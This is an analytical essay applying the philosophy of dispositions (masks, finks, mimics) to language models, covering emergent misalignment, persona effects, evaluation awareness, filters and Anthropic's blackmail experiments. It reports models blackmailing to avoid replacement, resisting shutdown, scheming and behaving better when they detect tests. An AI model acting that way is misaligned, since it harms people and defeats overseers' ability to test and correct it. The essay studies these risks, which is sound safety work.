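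Training can also alter the characters themselves, which in the formula means changing $P(y \mid k, x)$ as well as the weights. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 assigned characters, ten times per question and at a low temperature. After training on insecure code, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were 0 or 5, the ends of the scale, rose from 19% to 73%. Its answers also became less stable. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, its repeated answers varied by at least four points, compared with none before training. On average across the four models, a measure of repeatability fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the loss came from the extra training and not from its harmful content. The instability could mean that each character had become erratic, or that the instruction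 no longer determined which character was speaking.

The phenomenon may also be less robust than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct the model's bad behaviour almost at once, but that this was largely because the training responses differed in length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

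In none of these experiments did researchers ask an emergently misaligned model several unrelated questions in one conversation and count how often all the answers were bad. The closest evidence is a finding by Ududec and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and Butlin, that a model is difficult to steer back once it has turned malicious during a conversation. This favours a persistent character over independent lapses, but the conversation itself had made the model malicious, so the finding doesn't show what causes a 20% rate of bad answers to fresh questions.

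### How much comes from the model

Another way to test the idea is to give different models the same character and see how much the model still matters. *EigenBench* did this and attributed 79% of the variation in its scores to the instruction and 21% to the model. The scores were based on the models' judgments of one another's anonymized answers, mostly to questions from the online forum Reddit. The instructions were deliberately very different, ranging from "corporate" to "empathetic". Five nearly identical instructions would presumably have explained much less of the variation. The two shares add up to 100%, so there is no separate share for instructions that affect some models more than others.

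Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, found a very different split. They built small social networks of AI agents, gave each agent a persona and rotated which model played it. With two models in a network, the model explained 10.2% of the variance in comments received per post and the persona explained 8.6%. With four, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%. The same persona received about 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did.

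These results don't contradict each other, because a share of variance depends on the range of personas, the range of models and the behaviour measured. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how other agents reacted to a post, which may depend more on style than on values. A classifier could identify the model from an agent's choice of words 92% of the time and the persona only 33% of the time (though still 14 times better than chance), but neither percentage measures how much the model contributes to its dispositions overall.

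Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, compare individual decisions instead. They stopped 40 stories partway through, had six models play the characters from that point, and identified 3,846 consequential decisions. For each decision, they removed the description of the character's personality and goals, kept the name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. Another model rated how forceful each choice was on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force, threats, theft or deception.

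At about three quarters of the decisions, the model without the persona already made a choice that the persona allowed. Where the model and the persona differed, the model was more often the cautious one. For instance, the character Isolde Varne puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so in every interview during the story. But when her persona called for force, she backed down, and so did the model without the persona. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension.

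Zhang and colleagues describe the persona and the model as two factors that multiply:

$$P(a) = \frac{q(a)\, w(a)}{\sum_b q(b)\, w(b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the character takes action $a$ at a given point in the story, $q(a)$ is how strongly the persona calls for that action, and $w(a)$ is how readily the model produces it for any character. The sum runs over all actions $b$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a persona favours a threat over waiting by 0.8 to 0.2, but $w$ is 0.1 for a threat and 0.9 for waiting. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the character threatens in only 31% of cases. The model here also affects what each character does, whereas in a simple mixture it only determines which character appears.

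The experiment probably understates the influence of personas. With the persona removed, the model could still infer much of the personality from what the character had already done in the story. Resampling might have changed some choices even with the persona in place, which would instead make its influence look larger. But the cautious endings appeared under all six models, so the caution is unlikely to come from the characters.

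### Who has the disposition

Suppose a three-question test shows that our medical model behaves like a malicious doctor in 20% of conversations and like a good one in the rest. One could say that the malicious doctor is disposed to give bad advice and that the model is disposed only to simulate. Shanahan and colleagues lean this way, holding that the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and that there is no authentic voice behind the characters because it is "role-play all the way down". Ascribing the disposition to the character also helps with prediction, since after one bad answer we can use the character to predict what comes next.

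But the character's behaviour also depends on the model. When a persona in Zhang and colleagues' experiment called for crossing a line, GPT-5.5 did so 64% of the time and the other five models between 79% and 87%, though the decisions weren't identical because the stories had developed differently by then. Some dispositions may also belong to no character at all. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, users reliably get a misleading answer even though neither character is disposed to deceive anyone.

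Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything outside the characters has goals. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and only the characters it runs have goals. In between, a simple mechanism might pick whichever character served some goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if no character had that goal.

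One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences appearing in text written as the user. In the prompt, a user flips a coin to decide whether Claude will get a harmless puzzle about dice (heads) or have to help poison a city's water supply (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the network typically gave the two results about equal chances across many versions of the test. The network might have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything it writes. Either way, a theory that assigned the preference only to the Assistant's own lines would not account for this result.

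This is a reason to ascribe dispositions to the model, including dispositions to select characters. On this view, the medical model has a 20% chance of producing a malicious doctor in a new conversation. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs that figure, and retraining could change it without changing how the malicious doctor behaves when he appears.

The third option is to ascribe a disposition to both. The model is disposed, with probability 0.2, to produce the malicious doctor in response to a first question, and the malicious doctor is disposed, with probability 1, to give bad advice in response to any question. These claims are compatible because they involve different stimuli and different manifestations. This option seems best when there is a stable character. If the model produces only the careless doctor, ascribing a separate disposition to the character adds nothing,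 since the character and the model both give bad advice 20% of the time.

It also requires some way of counting characters. Beckmann and Butlin ask which entities in a language model, if any, have minds, and two of their candidates can be used to count characters. An instance-persona lasts for the part of a single conversation in which one character is active. A model-persona consists of the mechanisms that produce that character in every conversation. "The doctor in this chat will give bad advice again" is about an instance-persona, while "the Assistant in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is disposed to refuse dangerous requests" is about a model-persona.

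The main objection to counting a model-persona as one mind is that it shares no memories between conversations and can hold contradictory beliefs in two of them. This matters much less for dispositions, since two glasses from the same production line can be fragile in the same way without any connection between them. But model-personas do need fairly clear boundaries. If there is a continuous range of characters between the good doctor and the malicious one, there is no fact about how many doctors the model has, and a disposition to bring out "the malicious one" is hard to define. Beckmann and Butlin think there is partial evidence for distinct Assistant and malicious personas, but most of it comes from a few studies of open models.

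The engineer's 100 runs of the mailbox model fit any of these descriptions, because each run ended after one reply. The engineer could learn more by continuing each run with two more temptations of a different kind, such as chances to read private files and to falsify a report. If the model gives in to each temptation independently 12% of the time, it should give in to all three in about 0.17% of runs. If the threats come from a schemer character, the model should give in to all three in about 12% of runs.

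## Masks, finks and mimics in language models

Suppose the company puts a filter on the mailbox agent's outgoing mail and the threats stop arriving. This alone would not show that the model had changed. A model may have a bad disposition that something prevents it from displaying, or it may behave badly for some other reason. Philosophers call these interfering factors masks, finks and mimics. They introduced them as counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis, but they also affect what the engineer can conclude from 12 threats, or from a later test with none.

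### The packed glass, the wire and the styrofoam dish

A mask blocks the manifestation while the disposition remains. In Mark Johnston's example, someone fills a fragile glass with packing material, so it wouldn't break if struck. The glass still has the molecular structure that makes glasses fragile. Bird (2004) calls masks antidotes in *Antidotes all the way down?*, because poisons can be masked too. A person who swallows arsenic may survive by taking the drug dimercaprol, which leaves the arsenic as poisonous as before.

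A fink changes the disposition itself. C. B. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, attached to a dead wire. When a conductor is about to touch the wire, the machine makes the wire live while the contact lasts. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, although it isn't disposed to do so beforehand. The machine can also work the other way, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Lewis's sorcerer, who toughens a fragile glass as soon as anyone strikes it, is a fink of this second kind.

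The labels are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "reverse-cycle" for the machine that makes a live wire dead, while Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, attaches the "reverse" machine to the dead wire. Lewis's usage in *Finkish Dispositions* is easier to follow because it applies "finkish" to the disposition. A disposition is finkish if it would vanish when the stimulus arrived, and the lack of a disposition is finkish if the stimulus would supply it.

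According to Bird, a disposition normally shows itself through its causal basis together with suitable surroundings. A fink removes the basis, and a mask disturbs the surroundings. His example is an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If the man takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever someone provokes him, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue, he stays irascible and masks it.

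A mimic makes a thing show the manifestation of a disposition it lacks. Lewis's example is the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it doesn't seem fragile. Handfield and Bird use an iron pot that breaks when struck because a grenade is attached to it.

### A filter as a mask

Suppose a model produces a bad output in 2% of runs, and a filter stops 95% of those outputs. Users then see a bad output in 0.1% of runs (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). In 10,000 runs, the model still produces about 200 bad outputs, and about 10 reach users.

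Whether the filter masks a disposition or reduces it depends on which thing has the disposition. Handfield and Bird make this point with a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. A fail-safe mechanism drops boron rods into the pile as soon as the radiation rises, which stops the reaction. The uranium on its own is still disposed to melt down. The combination of uranium, rods and fail-safe is not. Similarly, the filter masks the network's 2% disposition, but the app, which includes the filter, only has a disposition of 0.1%. (Handfield and Bird assume that the fail-safe always works, which is why their whole system has no disposition to melt down at all.)

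Lewis suspected that talk of masks was only another way of describing the same facts. Instead of saying that an antidote masks a poison's disposition to kill, we can say that the poison is disposed to kill people who haven't taken the antidote. Likewise, we can say that a network is disposed to deliver bad outputs to users when there is no filter. This works for one known filter, but Bird explains why it can't be extended to every possible mask. Suppose someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, dies of a cobra bite. The venom's disposition to kill explains the death, but a disposition to kill people who have taken no antidote to any poison can't, because the victim had taken one. In the same way, a disposition to threaten people "when no safeguard is present" can't explain a threat that gets past a filter designed to catch leaked passwords.

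Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, offer a probabilistic treatment of masks. On their account, a kind of thing is disposed to give response $y$ to stimulus $x$ if there is some context $c$ in which bringing about $x$ makes $y$ more probable:

$$P(y \mid do(x, c)) > P(y \mid do(c))$$

The $do$ means that someone sets these conditions rather than observing them, which rules out cases where $x$ and $y$ go together only because of a common cause. The account also requires the probabilities to match the real causal structure. A sugar cube in shrink-wrap is soluble on this account, because water would make an unwrapped cube more likely to dissolve. The wrapping is a mask because it cancels the water's influence.

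In the mailbox example, let $x$ be the news of the replacement and $y$ the arrival of a threat in the manager's inbox. Suppose the model never threatens anyone without the news. With the filter off, the news raises the probability of a threat from 0 to 12%. With a perfect filter, the probability is 0 either way, so the filter is a mask. If the filter stops only 95% of threats, the news still raises the probability from 0 to 0.6%. The filter doesn't fully cancel the influence, so strictly it isn't a mask by their description. The obvious extension is to let masks come in degrees, with this one removing 95% of the effect.

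The filter's 95% catch rate depends on the mix of bad outputs, though. Suppose that 180 of the 200 bad outputs in 10,000 runs are blatant and 20 are veiled, and that the filter catches all of the blatant ones and half of the veiled ones. It then catches 190 of 200, or 95%. If users' requests change so that half of the bad outputs are veiled, the same filter catches only 150 of 200. Users then see bad outputs in 0.5% of runs, five times as often as before, although the network still produces them in 2% of runs.

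A more basic problem with Gebharter and Fischer's account is that a single context is enough to establish a disposition. They accept the surprising result that Martin's dead wire was disposed to conduct all along, since touching it leads to a current when the machine is on, and they conclude that finks are a kind of mask. The results are worse for language models. If the context includes an order to threaten anyone who brings bad news, then news of a replacement will make a threat more likely from almost any obedient model, so nearly every model would be disposed to threaten people who replace it. The account is more useful for describing how a mask works than for identifying which models have a disposition that could be masked.

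### Whether safety training masks a disposition or removes it

Safety training changes a model's weights, unlike a filter, which is outside them. After safety training, a model might no longer have a disposition to misbehave, or it might still have one, with something else in the weights blocking the disposition. The second possibility requires an intrinsic mask, which is a mask inside the thing whose disposition it blocks. Philosophers disagree about whether intrinsic masks or intrinsic finks can exist.

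Handfield and Bird argue against them by changing Lewis's story. Their sorcerer enchants the glass, giving the glass itself a property that would destroy its fragile structure if anyone struck it. They think this glass isn't fragile. Their case of Jim, whose body produces the enzyme that digests milk, led them to the same conclusion about intrinsic masks. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield follows Sungho Choi in using this to distinguish dispositions from properties such as shape. A triangle containing something that would turn it into a rectangle when anyone counted its corners would still be a triangle until then.

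Randolph Clarke, by contrast, accepts intrinsic finks. He describes a man strong enough to lift heavy objects who has an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches one. He also recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders and then dropped the ball. He thinks he was disposed to take the ball all the way, but his own disposition to drop it interfered. Lewis accepts intrinsic finks too, and concludes that the same glass can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, with the first disposition finkish. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept intrinsic ones.

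Choi objects that Clarke's reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but exposure to air and moisture gives it a dense, protective layer of oxide. If the man who can't lift anything is still strong, then by the same reasoning aluminium should be disposed to rust, and a healthy bird should be disposed to fall out of the sky.

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, tries to say when opposing dispositions are possible. He first points out that picking out a disposition requires specifying the circumstances as well as the stimulus and manifestation. A metallurgist sorting rods in her laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin might correctly say that some are disposed to break when dropped, and also correctly say that the same rods are not disposed to break when dropped in her kitchen. Likewise, a bird may be disposed to fall in a vacuum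 but not in ordinary air.

Kittle also thinks that some dispositions must manifest more often than others. If a bird has to fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can't also be disposed to fall in those circumstances unless falling in 10% or fewer is enough. But a young football player might count as disposed to score if he succeeds in 30% of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he does so in 20%. He can have both dispositions in the same circumstances, and one can interfere with the other. *Against Intrinsic Interferers* (Choi, 2017) replies that this doesn't give the distinction Kittle needs. The dispute was still open when Choi returned to it in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks* (2019).

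Applying Kittle's point about circumstances to language models, the claim that a trained-away behaviour is still "latent" can mean that it is now rare in ordinary contexts but still common in some others, as breaking is common only in the cold laboratory. For example, the models in *Conditional misalignment* misbehaved again when prompts resembled their bad training. This claim doesn't require a mask, because the conditional distribution already includes both kinds of context.

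The word "mask" adds a claim about the mechanism. It implies that the process that used to produce the bad behaviour is still intact and that something else blocks it. Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, proposes a test for such cases. His example is a robot called Batfink, which carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it. A built-in modulator disconnects the battery at the first touch, so the robot is safe. Tugby argues that Batfink is nevertheless disposed to electrocute people:

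1. If someone detached the modulator, Batfink would be disposed to electrocute people.
2. Detaching it would give the rest of the robot no new positive property, only the absence of a modulator.
3. An absence can't give a thing a new disposition.
4. So Batfink had the disposition all along.

He turns this into two conditions that together are enough to show that a disposition has an intrinsic fink. The object must have a part that people would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and it must be possible to remove the supposed fink without adding anything positive. Aluminium fails the second condition because only a different substance, such as an alloy, would lack the protective layer. Tugby thinks the bird really is disposed to fall because it has to work so hard to stay up.

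Step 3 can be disputed. Lewis holds that absences make a causal difference and deliberately allows them to count among the causal bases of dispositions. Someone who agrees can say that Batfink becomes dangerous only when it loses the modulator.

The test also gives odd results for language models. Suppose safety training changes one of a network's parameters from 0.8 to 0.3. The developer could store the change, −0.5, as a separate add-on and add it to the 0.8 every time the network runs. The original parameters would then remain as a part of the network, and removing the add-on would leave them unchanged, so this case seems to pass Tugby's test. The developer could also just store 0.3. Nothing in this second network is recognisably the old part, so it's hard to see how it could pass, yet the two networks compute the same probabilities in every context (apart from rounding). Tugby could point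 out that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the second network may have a masked disposition too. But then the test can't settle the usual case, in which training changes very many parameters at once.

It seems better to ask what evidence would show whether training removed a disposition or only masked it. If training removed it, the behaviour should be rare across many contexts, including ones like those that used to produce it. If training only masked it, there should be signs of an intact process, such as internal activity that still favours the bad behaviour until a later step blocks it. Kutasov and colleagues' training reduced blackmail in situations it hadn't covered, which is encouraging on the first point. But *Conditional misalignment* shows that success on ordinary tests can be misleading. Neither result shows whether the old process is intact, because a network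 could have learned a new rule that gives the same outputs.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines, across the stages of training, a direction in the network's internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. In two Olmo 3 models, the base network already had such a direction. The first stage of post-training changed the direction and made the separation clearer, and the later stages left it almost unchanged (the similarity between stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical). Post-training can therefore preserve and sharpen a feature learned in pre-training. This makes it plausible that other features survive too, but the feature studied wasn't a disposition to misbehave, and the result is only weak evidence about features that developers deliberately try to remove.

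### Models that recognise tests

Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, its bad disposition may seem finkish, because Lewis defines a finkish disposition as one that "would straight away vanish if put to the test".

But he means that the stimulus occurs, whether or not anyone is examining the thing. A finkishly fragile glass wouldn't break, no matter who struck it, as long as the sorcerer was watching. A model that behaves well only in evaluations would still misbehave if the same sort of temptation arose in a real mailbox, which is why people worry about it.

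A fink also has nothing to remove from the weights, because an ordinary deployed model's weights stay the same while it reads a prompt and writes a reply. If $x$ is a temptation in a real mailbox and $x'$ is the same temptation with signs of a test, the weights assign one distribution to $x$ and another to $x'$. The weights have both tendencies the whole time. The model is sensitive to the stimulus, like a man who swears among friends but never in front of his grandmother.

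Researchers have built models that have this sort of sensitivity so that they can study it. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which label the kind of data a piece of code handles, when it takes itself to be under evaluation. The hints are a harmless marker that is easy to count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also uses a marker behaviour that depends on whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the situation was an evaluation made the marker more frequent on every dataset, and adding one saying that it was not reduced the frequency almost to zero.

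A sentence that described the situation as a real deployment had a much weaker effect than the denial. The paper's explanation is that a company can still evaluate a model after deploying it. The stimulus is therefore easy to misdescribe. "Shows the marker when the prompt suggests an evaluation" fits this model better than "behaves well in tests and badly in deployment".

Because researchers train these models to react to evaluations, the results show that a network can have such a disposition, but not how common it is. Other work measures whether ordinary models can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as "the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment contexts" and measures it by asking models to classify transcripts. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best scores among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95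 for transcripts of agents at work. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

Recognising a test when asked, thinking about it unprompted and acting on it are three different things. Heidari and colleagues compared the first two in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Following Hua and colleagues, they started with 16 pairs of prompts meant to differ in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in internal activity as a direction for classifying other prompts. They then had another language model check whether the models' replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test mentioned or hinted at being evaluated.

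| Measure | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Separation of test prompts from real conversations, at the best layer | Above 0.7 for every model (guessing scores 0.5) |
| Replies with any sign of evaluation awareness | 0.17% to 6.1% |
| Correlation between the internal measure and those signs, prompt by prompt | Below 0.19 |

So the networks could partly tell tests from conversations internally, but their replies rarely mentioned being tested. A low rate of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't registered a test. Shifting the internal activity in the test-like direction made the models more likely to mention evaluation, which suggests that the direction is related to evaluation. But benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic and style, and a network might separate them on that basis without representing anything as a test. The study also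 didn't measure whether the models behaved better on prompts that produced the most test-like internal activity.

These uncertainties already affect safety testing. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### Characters that disappear

Finks are more plausible for characters than for weights, because a character that forms during a conversation depends on the text so far, and each new message changes that text.

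Suppose that after several messages the mixture puts a weight of 0.9 on a schemer, who always gives in to temptation, and 0.1 on a loyal clerk, who never does. An ordinary temptation would leave these weights unchanged and lead to misconduct 90% of the time. But the next temptation arrives in a stilted email that looks like part of a test, and reading it reverses the weights, so the chance of misconduct falls to 10%. The conversation was disposed to go wrong when a temptation came, but this temptation removed most of that disposition before the model could act on it.

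Lewis points out that a finkish disposition only has to vanish before the process of manifesting it is complete, so it doesn't have to vanish instantly, as some philosophers who find finks far-fetched suppose. A circuit breaker is fast enough if it cuts the current before it can electrocute anyone. A network also has enough time, because it reads the whole message before it writes the first token of its reply, and a threat takes many tokens to write.

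The natural temptation and the suspicious one may simply be two stimuli that draw different responses. Presenting another natural temptation later in the same conversation would test this. The rate of misconduct should return to 90% if only suspicious messages draw the different response, but stay at about 10% if the suspicious email acted as a fink.

A lasting change could also mean that the schemer is still there but hiding, because the suspicious email remains in the text and makes him cautious. His disposition would then be masked, like that of Bird's irascible man biting his tongue. The observed rate could be 10% whether he is hiding or gone. A convincing message that the test was over might distinguish the two cases, since a hidden schemer should then start misbehaving again, but it could also bring back a schemer who had gone.

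It also matters what is supposed to have lost the disposition. If the clerk replaces the schemer, the schemer hasn't become honest, any more than a glass becomes tough when someone swaps it for a steel cup. The conversation is what persists and changes, or what Beckmann and Butlin would call the instance, if an instance can outlast a change of character. The model's own reading of the email causes the change, so Handfield and Bird would probably treat it as an intrinsic fink of the whole system. They would say the weights and the conversation together were never disposed to give in to suspicious temptations, which fits the conditional distribution.

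A conversation can also finkishly lack a disposition. If the news of the replacement itself brings out the schemer, the conversation had no disposition to threaten anyone until the news arrived. The weights, however, were disposed from the start to produce a schemer in response to such news.

### Scripted scenarios as mimics

In Anthropic's blackmail test, an executive with a secret is about to replace an AI agent, and the agent has no harmless way to prevent it. One could say that the test works like the Hater of Styrofoam. The prompt reads like the first half of a thriller, and the model writes the second half because that is how such stories go. On this view, the model has no disposition to blackmail people, and the test shows only that it can continue a story.

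Gebharter and Fischer's account helps to separate different versions of this complaint. They discuss a concrete block that someone hits with a sledgehammer just as it lands after a fall. The fall makes no difference to whether it breaks, so this is a true mimic. The Hater is different because he acts only when someone strikes the dish. They conclude that striking causes the breaking through him, that he is no mimic, and that styrofoam is disposed to break when struck. The same comparison is possible for invented versions of the mailbox test:

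| Mailbox | Threats with news of a replacement | Threats without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correspondence | 0% | 0% |
| Includes a direct order to threaten the manager | 90% | 90% |
| Reads like a thriller | 60% | 0% |

With the direct order, the news makes no difference, like the fall of the concrete block. These threats mimic a disposition to threaten people in response to news of a replacement. They also display a real disposition to obey an order to threaten someone. Whether something is a mimic therefore depends on which disposition is in question. In the thriller, the news does make a difference, so the threats are a response to it, although only in an unusual setting. (Experiments that vary one feature of a scenario at a time can reveal which of these patterns a real model follows.)

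Gebharter and Fischer would ascribe the disposition to the thriller model, because one context is enough. But a skilled writer could probably find such a context for almost any model. The proportion account is stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Manley and Wasserman handle mimics by pointing out that a steel bar would break in very few of the cases where someone strikes it, even if it would break in the actual case. If the thriller mailbox is one of very few in which the news leads to threats, the model isn't disposed to threaten people who replace it, though it is disposed to do so in mailboxes like that one.

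However, real deployments contain such scripts too. Real executives have affairs, companies replace software, and users ask models to write thrillers. If one mailbox in 100,000 read like the thriller and contained the news, 10 million mailboxes would include about 100 of these, leading to about 60 threats. Choi's approach fits these cases well. In his view, a styrofoam dish near the Hater is disposed to break when struck, and anyone carrying dishes past the Hater should pack them carefully.

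A defender of the thriller model could say that it treats the test as fiction and would act differently if the stakes were real. That requires the model to be able to tell the two apart. The network receives only text, so if a real mailbox contained exactly the same text, the probability of a threat would be the same 60%. If real mailboxes usually differ from the test in ways the model detects, the test is weak evidence about how it would act in them. The evidence on evaluation awareness suggests that models can often, but not always, detect such differences. A model that recognises a contrived scenario may therefore look worse than it would be in real use, if it plays along with the story, or better, if it behaves well because it is being tested.

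Even when the outputs are the same, people may care how the model produces them. Lewis observes that "fragile" seems to require breaking by a direct and standard process, which is why the styrofoam dish doesn't clearly count. But "lethal" has no such requirement for viruses. HIV weakens the body's defences and lets other infections kill, and everyone still calls it lethal. "Disposed to send threatening emails" is like "lethal". A manager who receives such an email has the same problem whether the model was continuing a thriller or trying to avoid replacement. "Disposed to protect itself from replacement" is more like "fragile", because it is partly about the process, and a threat that the model wrote only to finish a story would not display that disposition.

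## From observed outputs to a claim about a disposition

If the engineer runs the mailbox model only once and it writes a threat, that output proves that the model can write one. Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM, which picks every token with equal probability, can write one too. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would write any particular 200-token threat about once in $10^{940}$ attempts, so nobody would call it disposed to threaten people.

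The engineer does learn something from seeing the threat on the first run, which would be very unlikely if the true rate were one in a million. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The interval is 2.5% to 100% for one threat in one run, 0.03% to 5.4% for one in 100 runs, and 0.0003% to 0.06% for one in 10,000. A screenshot of a threat is therefore weak evidence unless whoever publishes it also reports how many runs it took and how many prompts they tried first.

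Whether a system can produce a given text at all depends on its sampler. A top-k sampler keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and a nucleus sampler keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In the example where "help" has a probability of 0.67, "stop" 0.24 and "tell" 0.09, a nucleus sampler set to 0.9 would keep "help" and "stop" and never pick "tell". A plain sampler using the same weights would pick "tell" 9% of the time.

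### Capability and propensity

Many evaluations don't separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines capability as the ability to perform an act and propensity as the tendency to attempt it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that people don't want), admits in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that its own tests measure both in a way that makes them hard to separate.

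On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They keep the quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at that task. They suggest testing this by changing the input. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" also gives the right sum, but it would still answer 57 if the number changed, so it wasn't trying to add.

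The engineer could do the same with the mailbox. If the model is trying to blackmail the manager, replacing his affair with tax fraud should change the secret it threatens to reveal, while replacing one newsletter with another should make no difference. Because the model samples its outputs, two runs of the same prompt will usually differ, so the engineer would have to compare many runs of each version.

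After identifying the attempts, Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards all other runs and measures the attempts' success rate. In the mailbox test, the 88 harmless runs are discarded. If all 12 attempts produced a credible threat, the model is able to threaten people, and it would be just as able if those 12 attempts had come from a million runs. The protocol is designed not to measure propensity, which is how often the model tries.

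The two combine by multiplication:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose one model attempts a threat in 12% of runs and always writes a credible one. Another attempts a threat in 60% of runs but garbles four out of five. Both send credible threats in 12% of runs, so a test that counts only credible threats can't distinguish them. The second model has a much stronger propensity to make threats, and it could become far more dangerous if its developers improved its writing.

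*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability on a given problem by its success rate, whether or not the model tried. A rate below about 2.3% counts as incapability, a rate of at least 12.5% as reliable capability, and anything in between as transitional. This is reasonable for the algebra problems in the paper, which a model presumably almost always tries to solve. It would give the wrong result for threats, because a model that could write a perfect threat but hardly ever did so would count as incapable.

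### What 12 threats in 100 runs establish

So far we have assumed that the mailbox model's true rate is exactly 12%. An engineer who has seen only 12 threats in 100 runs can conclude that the rate is probably between about 7% and 20%. (Different formulas give slightly different endpoints.) Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many runs. With 120 threats in 1,000 runs, the interval would be about 10% to 14%.

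A test that produces no threats leaves some uncertainty too. Wang and colleagues use the "rule of three", which puts the upper end of the interval at about $3/K$ when the behavior never occurs in $K$ runs. After 100 harmless runs, the true rate of threats could still be as high as about 3%.

These intervals cover only this prompt, these weights and these sampler settings. A small change to the prompt can move the rate far outside them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a request, then had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million when the request asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% for the worst rewording, which asked how to spread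 xenophobic beliefs most "potently". Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording.

The 7–20% interval therefore estimates the expected rate for a distribution $D$ that contains a single prompt. To support a claim about replacement news in general, the engineer would have to sample prompts as well as runs. By spreading the same 100 runs over 100 different mailboxes, the engineer would learn more about the model's behavior across mailboxes but almost nothing about its rate for any one of them.

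### The blackmail experiments and their critics

The dispute over Anthropic's main blackmail result is about the scenario, and sampling error is a minor problem. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%.

Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described how his team built the study's scenario in an interview for Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* If the model tried to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying he was on a plane and couldn't be reached. They kept closing off options until the harmful one looked best. Lynch pointed out that the model could always have accepted its replacement. He also said the aim was a demonstration that was "as shockingly harmful as possible".

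Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, object that such a scenario reveals relatively little about a model's propensity, because nobody knows whether the model would do the same in a less contrived one. They compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

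Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has a weak theoretical basis, and draws exaggerated conclusions. Two of their points bear directly on random outputs. First, they argue that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline. Some bad outputs will occur by chance or because of quirks in the input, so a rate above zero doesn't by itself indicate a bad goal. Second, an alarming story can make an ordinary result look sinister. For example, researchers have told models to complete a task at all costs and also to allow a shutdown, and the models sometimes resisted the shutdown. For comparison, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend dessert A while informing it that dessert B is better. A model that wavered between the desserts would show formally the same pattern, but nobody would consider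 it a threat to humanity.

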